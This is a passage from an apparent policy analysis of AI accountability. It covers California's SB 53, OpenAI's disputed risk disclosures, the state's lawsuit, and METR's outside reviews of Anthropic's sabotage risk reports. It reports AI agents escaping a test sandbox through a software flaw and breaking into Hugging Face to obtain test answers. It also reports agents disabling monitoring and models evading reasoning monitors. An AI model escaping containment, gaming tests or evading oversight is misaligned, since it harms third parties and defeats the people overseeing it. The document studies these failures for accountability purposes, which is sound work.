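| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All, but only large ones must cover catastrophic risk | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
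| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery | All | The same office, in confidence |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it | All | – |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its justification for the change within 30 days.

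Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases the model, and must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in a system card, so SB 53 in effect makes part of the system card mandatory. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted information for five years.

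Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement does not violate this rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Staff may be the only people who can tell that a safety report is false, and SB 53 protects some of them. The protection covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain colleagues, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures.

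San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's narrow whistleblower protections, which leave out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, freelancers and board members. Excluded employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but a contractor who ran a test and then saw the company misreport it may have no protection under either law.

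A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have some of the same duties.

### The company writes the rules

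SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise about each. For example, it can set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability high or low, and it is then legally bound by that choice. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, describing the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

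Those plans have been weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent. A company could comply with SB 53 by following a framework that omits most of what an aviation regulator would expect.

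*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, compares the law with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed. That version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under such a rule, a court could find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had done everything it promised.

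Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, says SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best ones. Gallagher, who reports this view, agrees that politicians should not write technical standards but wants an independent body to write them, as one does for company accounts. Ball's argument is a good reason to leave the choice of tests to people who understand the models, but a weaker reason to let a company decide how much danger is acceptable in a model it wants to sell.

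### The missing risk tiers

The first public dispute came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project complained that the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

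OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that this one could not. It acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Some outside researchers who read the framework did not find it ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

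In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It uses tiers from 1 to 3 to describe how dangerous a model's capabilities are. For loss of control, a tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A tier 2 model performs about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. A tier 3 model could escape human control without monitors reliably noticing.

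OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project complained that none of the three system cards gave a tier in any category (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The cards did report results under the older Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity. A reader might reasonably infer that Astra belongs in tier 3 for cyber offence, because the two levels have similar descriptions. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so readers could not infer a tier for that category in the same way.

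OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on wording it wrote itself. In its framework, OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it does not expressly commit to publishing each tier. Forlini describes a firmer commitment, to assign each model a tier in every category. The complaint about harmful manipulation is weak, because OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and defines no tiers for it, and because manipulation is not one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53.

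The complaint is much stronger for loss of control. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk. SB 53 separately requires the company to publish a summary of the results of any catastrophic risk assessment it carries out under the framework. OpenAI therefore had to summarise the result if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and it seems to have departed from its framework if it did not.

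OpenAI might answer that it published the substance in another form. In Astra's system card, OpenAI disclosed that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It also said that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions. The disclosure about evasion is directly relevant to the difference between tiers 1 and 2, because the description of tier 2 includes evading that kind of monitoring. But readers still had to guess which tier OpenAI thought applied, and therefore whether it considered its own threshold crossed.

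The public record contains no official decision on the tiers. On 1 October, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentioned that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, but the formal investigation it described concerned a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face. If the state won on all three releases and a court treated each as one violation, the penalty would be at most $3 million, while Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion.

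### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

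About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. It detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

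*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack, which exposed five datasets, below the threshold at which SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires serious physical harm or a catastrophe. It covers death or injury resulting from theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

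One part of the definition applies even if no one is hurt. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply, but would then have to show that breaking out through a software flaw was deceptive and demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

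Later events may fit this part of the definition better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI also filed an incident report, because SB 53 exempts those reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the reports.

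The other public duties did not help either. A transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to third parties, and OpenAI was still developing at least one of these models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, lists other incidents that SB 53 did not cover, including break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May. It also notes that an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required companies to hire third-party auditors, which SB 53 does not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

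### The lawsuit of November 2026

Other states reacted before California sued. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, a group of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all records about the attack. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November.

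The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state argues that these statements were misleading because OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, broke its internal policies and kept testing. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

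The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but has not yet proved. No court has found that OpenAI misled anyone. OpenAI acknowledged some of the underlying facts in August, when it said that models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

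OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

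The complaint's introduction attributes the alleged assurances to OpenAI without naming a system card, framework or other publication as their source. Boone identifies two OpenAI publications that the state does rely on, but the state uses them as admissions. They are the October report about agents disabling monitoring and a November research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

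OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains statements of the kind the state describes. It states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that the company limits outgoing connections unless someone allows them, and that the company continuously monitors its environments. Although these statements may seem false after July, OpenAI could defend the one about sandboxes in two ways. It appears in a passage on insider threats, in a chapter on security, so OpenAI could argue that it described protection against dishonest staff rather than against the models. OpenAI could also say that the sandbox existed but failed.

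The lawsuit relies mainly on laws older than SB 53. Its title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state likely chose these laws in part because they offer more useful remedies. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties when the attorney general sues a developer for breaking its rules on documents, statements and incident reports. Under the older laws, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, repay money it obtained improperly and remove the danger.

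The penalties under the two laws also differ. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

### Comparing public statements with internal records

Outsiders could not have tested OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes just by reading them. The evidence came from Hugging Face, which noticed that it was under attack. The state could then demand records and ask questions that OpenAI had to answer. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

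Unlike a reader of a system card, a regulator with both numbers can compare what a company told the public with what the company knew, and ask a judge to decide whether the public statement was misleading. This makes self-written documentation enforceable, because the state need only show that the company's own words did not match the facts.

The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove deception, because some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, OpenAI may still have been investigating others, and SB 53 does not require developers to report incidents below its threshold. But a customer who had read that OpenAI tested its models under constant oversight would surely have wanted to know that it had lost control of them dozens of times.

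Regulators can identify some violations without internal records. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by comparing two sets of public documents. Omissions like that are easy for anyone to find, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty for them. A false statement about monitoring is harder to detect because the evidence is in the company's logs and messages.

Legal powers do not guarantee access to that evidence. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If the state is right, it sued before seeing most of the relevant records and will need the court's help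 to get them. SB 53's requirement to keep unredacted information would not help much, because it covers only what a company removed from documents it published under the law, not the logs of every test.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

If a company can be sued over a specific statement, its lawyers have a reason to make the statement less specific. They might replace "We monitor every test session," which a regulator could disprove by finding one unmonitored session, with "We monitor testing as appropriate." The vaguer statement is nearly impossible to disprove, but it gives readers almost no useful information.

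Anthropic's documents are consistent with this concern. Gallagher reports that Anthropic did not submit its detailed, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. It wrote a separate compliance framework, which is much thinner and defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them.

OpenAI made a similar division in May, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the document with which SB 53 requires it to comply. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project had treated as binding under SB 53 in February, included internal practices that went beyond current legal requirements. Much of the new framework leaves room for discretion. For instance, OpenAI tailors its safeguards "as appropriate" and "may" consult outside experts.

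However, a company cannot escape all liability by moving its details to a voluntary document. SB 53 bans misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk wherever the company makes them, and the Unfair Competition Law is even broader. If OpenAI claimed in its Preparedness Framework to have run a test it had not run, the state could still act. The company does gain the freedom to depart from a voluntary promise, as long as it does not mislead people about having done so.

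It is also unclear whether the law caused the vagueness. Companies were already loosening their commitments, as the discussion of unannounced changes to safety frameworks showed, and Stelling and colleagues gave their low scores before SB 53 took effect. Legal duties also led to at least one addition. OpenAI's legal framework has tiers for loss of control, a risk that, according to the Midas Project, its voluntary framework does not assess. Critics could therefore point to a specific gap in September.

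If companies were liable only for false statements, they would tend to benefit from silence, since a company that had never described its sandboxes could not have misled anyone about them. Two things limit that incentive in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish something on each of its ten subjects, although it sets no minimum level of detail. The state's public nuisance claim concerns what OpenAI did, so saying less would not have been a defence to it. On that claim, the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

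### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the previous year. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to request changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

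The proposal would close part of the gap that the attack exposed, but OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. An agent that took over OpenAI's own systems without reaching anyone else's would not meet that definition, although such a break-in might be the best warning of a worse one.

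OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want stricter rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, said that monitoring and extra staff would cost smaller competitors proportionally more, which could protect established companies. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state regulation in 2025. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. The concern would be more serious if the amendments covered small developers, but most of SB 53's existing duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

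### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 see its reliance on companies' own accounts as a deliberate first step. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited when it passed the law, based its recommendations on "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues argue that legislators could now easily entrench the wrong rules or act too late, and that this approach produces evidence for better laws later.

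It is a reasonable defence of letting companies write the first draft, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries of risk assessments rather than the underlying tests, and companies must disclose how far they used third-party evaluators but need not use any. When the attorney general's office tried to verify OpenAI's claims, it used a subpoena and, by its own account, got little. Singer and colleagues recognise some of this, and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate and ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

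The report also discloses that people who worked on it have since joined organisations it discusses: one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. These moves do not invalidate the argument, and people with this expertise have few other places to work. But they are relevant because the report recommends how far to trust companies.

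### Reports to a European regulator

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on private reporting. A company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on each of its most capable models and keep the report up to date. It must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's framework commits the company to revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, and to consider every six months whether its most capable models need an update. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified model.

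The code also demands more of the framework itself. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that goes beyond best practice. That gives a regulator some basis for objecting that a company's rules are too weak, even if the company follows them.

A private report can include details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and officials can ask about anything that seems to be missing. But the Midas Project could not have found missing risk tiers in a document that only the AI Office had seen. OpenAI's framework treats the European report and California's transparency report as the same document, although only California requires the company to publish its results.

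## Outside review of a developer's own report: Anthropic and METR

Anthropic has voluntarily shown some of its records to METR and let METR publish an opinion on them, whereas California had to subpoena OpenAI's. Since 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports, in which it argues how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR reviewed two of these reports and one section of a third. It accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but its questions also exposed two mistakes, and in the last review it found Anthropic's evidence too weak to support the conclusion.

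### What METR saw and concluded

Two of the reports concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses a report on Claude Opus 4.6. The third is a general risk report from February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines only Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

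| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of review | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| Non-public evidence | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, staff interviews | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results |
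| Anthropic's control over publication | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point | Could redact or veto; changed nothing |
| METR's verdict | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | METR's objections fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones | METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one, expecting corrections |

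METR could also judge what Anthropic had redacted from the public versions. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text in the pilot report, and METR thought the redactions were reasonable. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, which METR accepted, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Such judgements help address selective disclosure, because readers of the public version cannot tell whether a redacted passage contains bad news.

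### Two mistakes

At the start of the pilot review, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. Several concerned whether training might have made the model's written reasoning look more innocent than it was. Researchers check that reasoning for signs of trouble, so it is poor evidence if training has distorted it. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. The company's own staff found the evidence, which suggests that nobody had been hiding it, but they had not looked hard enough until METR asked.

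The other mistake concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In the February risk report, the company wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. According to the fuller account in the model's system card, three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but they gave different answers after Anthropic followed up.

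In its March review of the sabotage report, METR repeated that all five had changed their answers. For the next review, it obtained more detail about the survey, and Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) explained in May that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An outside reviewer can therefore repeat a company's error until it learns what the underlying records contain.

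One answer out of 16 made little difference. The questionnaire itself was a bigger problem, because the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent. It also objected that the survey's wording suggested the expected answer, and that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

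### Accepting the conclusion but not the evidence

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated research if it had relied only on the original report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had shown the model's limits, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly about sabotage in March, saying that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident.

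That evidence is legitimate, but nobody could have had it when Anthropic decided to release the model. Anthropic published the sabotage report on 10 February, METR officially began its review the next day, and the review came out on 12 March. A review on that schedule can correct the public record, but it comes too late to stop a bad release.

METR's main objections in March were that Anthropic's behavioural tests might not be sensitive enough, because models can sometimes recognise a test, and that the company had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. METR declined to endorse one of the four general claims behind Anthropic's case, recording its view of that claim as "uncertain".

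Anthropic resolved some objections by sending METR information that was not in the public report. In one case, Anthropic told METR that a published experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. Readers have to rely on METR's account of these exchanges, although METR marks where private information changed its assessment.

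The three reviews tested Anthropic's reasoning much more thoroughly than its factual claims, because METR also had to take the company's word for a good deal. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for successive models, and it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with survey respondents. To test Anthropic's answers in the pilot review, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it had completed only one such interview by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

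### Who could block a review

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read each review before publication. In 2025, METR understood that Anthropic did this to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. In the two 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It never used the veto, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if nothing appeared. But a reviewer who knows the company can suppress a review has a reason to soften it, and readers couldn't tell if that happened. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

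METR has already worked on better terms. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

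Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy sets stricter conditions for outside reviews than METR worked under in spring. Anthropic says that reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. Neither a reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic staff. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, has had the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

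However, the policy seldom requires a review. It does so only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions are so significant that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and can rewrite the threshold, as it did between February and August.

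The Trust did not ask for a review of the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least do so next time. He was also grateful that Anthropic had volunteered so much information, "some of it rather alarming". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed three things that would settle the questions the report raised, including outside review, which it named first, and an incident that Anthropic had redacted.

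Anthropic included a review by Claude, which criticised parts of the report. Claude may be a useful proofreader, but it is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, GovAI concluded that the company's risk reports made it more transparent but still relied largely on self-reporting.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment would reduce that reliance by giving independent evaluators, usually working in the company's offices, much the same access as employees have to its systems, staff and documents. The evaluators could read records themselves instead of waiting for a summary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

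Two trials took place in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

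The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host more assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. How much the public benefits will depend partly on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Charnock and colleagues set out four options.

| What the evaluators publish | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place |
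| A statement that the assessment took place | Someone looked, but not what they found |
| A summary | The main findings, with little of the evidence |
| A detailed report | The scope, findings, evidence and limitations, and any advice the company has not followed |

A bare statement that a review took place may be worse than publishing nothing, since the company can cite it as an endorsement whatever the evaluators found. A summary can also mislead. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be a true summary of METR's May review, but it would omit that METR thought the report had failed to establish this. Only a detailed report gives readers something to rely on, and the parties need to agree before the assessment starts that they will publish one. Otherwise a company could publish good results in full and, when the results are bad, disclose only that a review took place.

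Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then have to say publicly which of their recommendations it intended to adopt. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body. This would supply some of the consequences that Bovens thought accountability required and that METR's reviews could not supply.

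### How much an auditor takes on trust

Readers also need to know how far an auditor relied on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions.

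Level 1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to move soon to level 2, where auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

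METR's three reviews seem closest to level 1. A reader can infer from them that Anthropic's conclusions are reasonable if what the company told METR is true. This is valuable to someone who worries about careless reasoning, but of limited use to someone who suspects dishonesty. Only level 4 would remove the need to assume that the company told the truth, so for now no audit can fully reassure a reader who doubts it.

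Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw them automatically when those conditions change. METR's May review was accurate about Opus 4.6, but METR specified that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model in April, and it was the company's most capable when the review was published.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

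For *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper examined evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. In its three reviews, METR gives much more information about access and contract terms but doesn't say whether Anthropic paid for the reviews. METR has said elsewhere that it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

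Even an unpaid reviewer needs the company's permission to see anything, and the company can choose a more lenient one next time. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Some proponents of more auditing also have a stake in it. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which test or evaluate AI systems.

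The best evidence of what can happen when firms choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, were audited under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

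Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants' emissions varied).

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. The comparison with AI is also inexact. Auditors in Gujarat depended on fees from the plants for their income, whereas METR does not depend on Anthropic for its income. A second team can also remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but no instrument measures the risk of a catastrophe. Still, a second reviewer could recheck many of the facts behind a risk report, such as how many people answered a survey.

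The experiment is most relevant to laws that let a company hire its own auditor. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable opinion, and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A central fund like Gujarat's would be an obvious option.

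### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

Companies have reasonable objections to outside review. It takes up the time of the staff who know the systems best. At Anthropic, for example, somebody had to answer METR's two dozen questions. Charnock and colleagues think that standard contracts and a designated contact in each company would reduce the time required. They are less reassuring about legal risk, because an evaluator may discover misconduct and a court may later compel disclosure. The public would not want companies fully shielded from that risk, and clear rules for handling findings can only reduce it.

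Secrecy is a weaker objection to outside review than it may seem. METR read the redacted parts of two sabotage reports and still published long, critical reviews, with only one small change to protect confidential information. Evaluators on site will see more secrets, some by accident, but the company can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and restrict what they take home. Such control is harder when it sends documents outside.

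The shortage of competent reviewers is the most serious practical problem. Anthropic says in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviews of this kind. METR left the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons out of its review, and said it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research was a good early indicator for such fields. Assigning auditors at random, as the Gujarat reform did, requires a pool of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting several organisations combine their expertise, and creating a separate body to check the auditors' work. These measures would take years to put in place, and expanding the pool of auditors too quickly could produce ones who only tick boxes.

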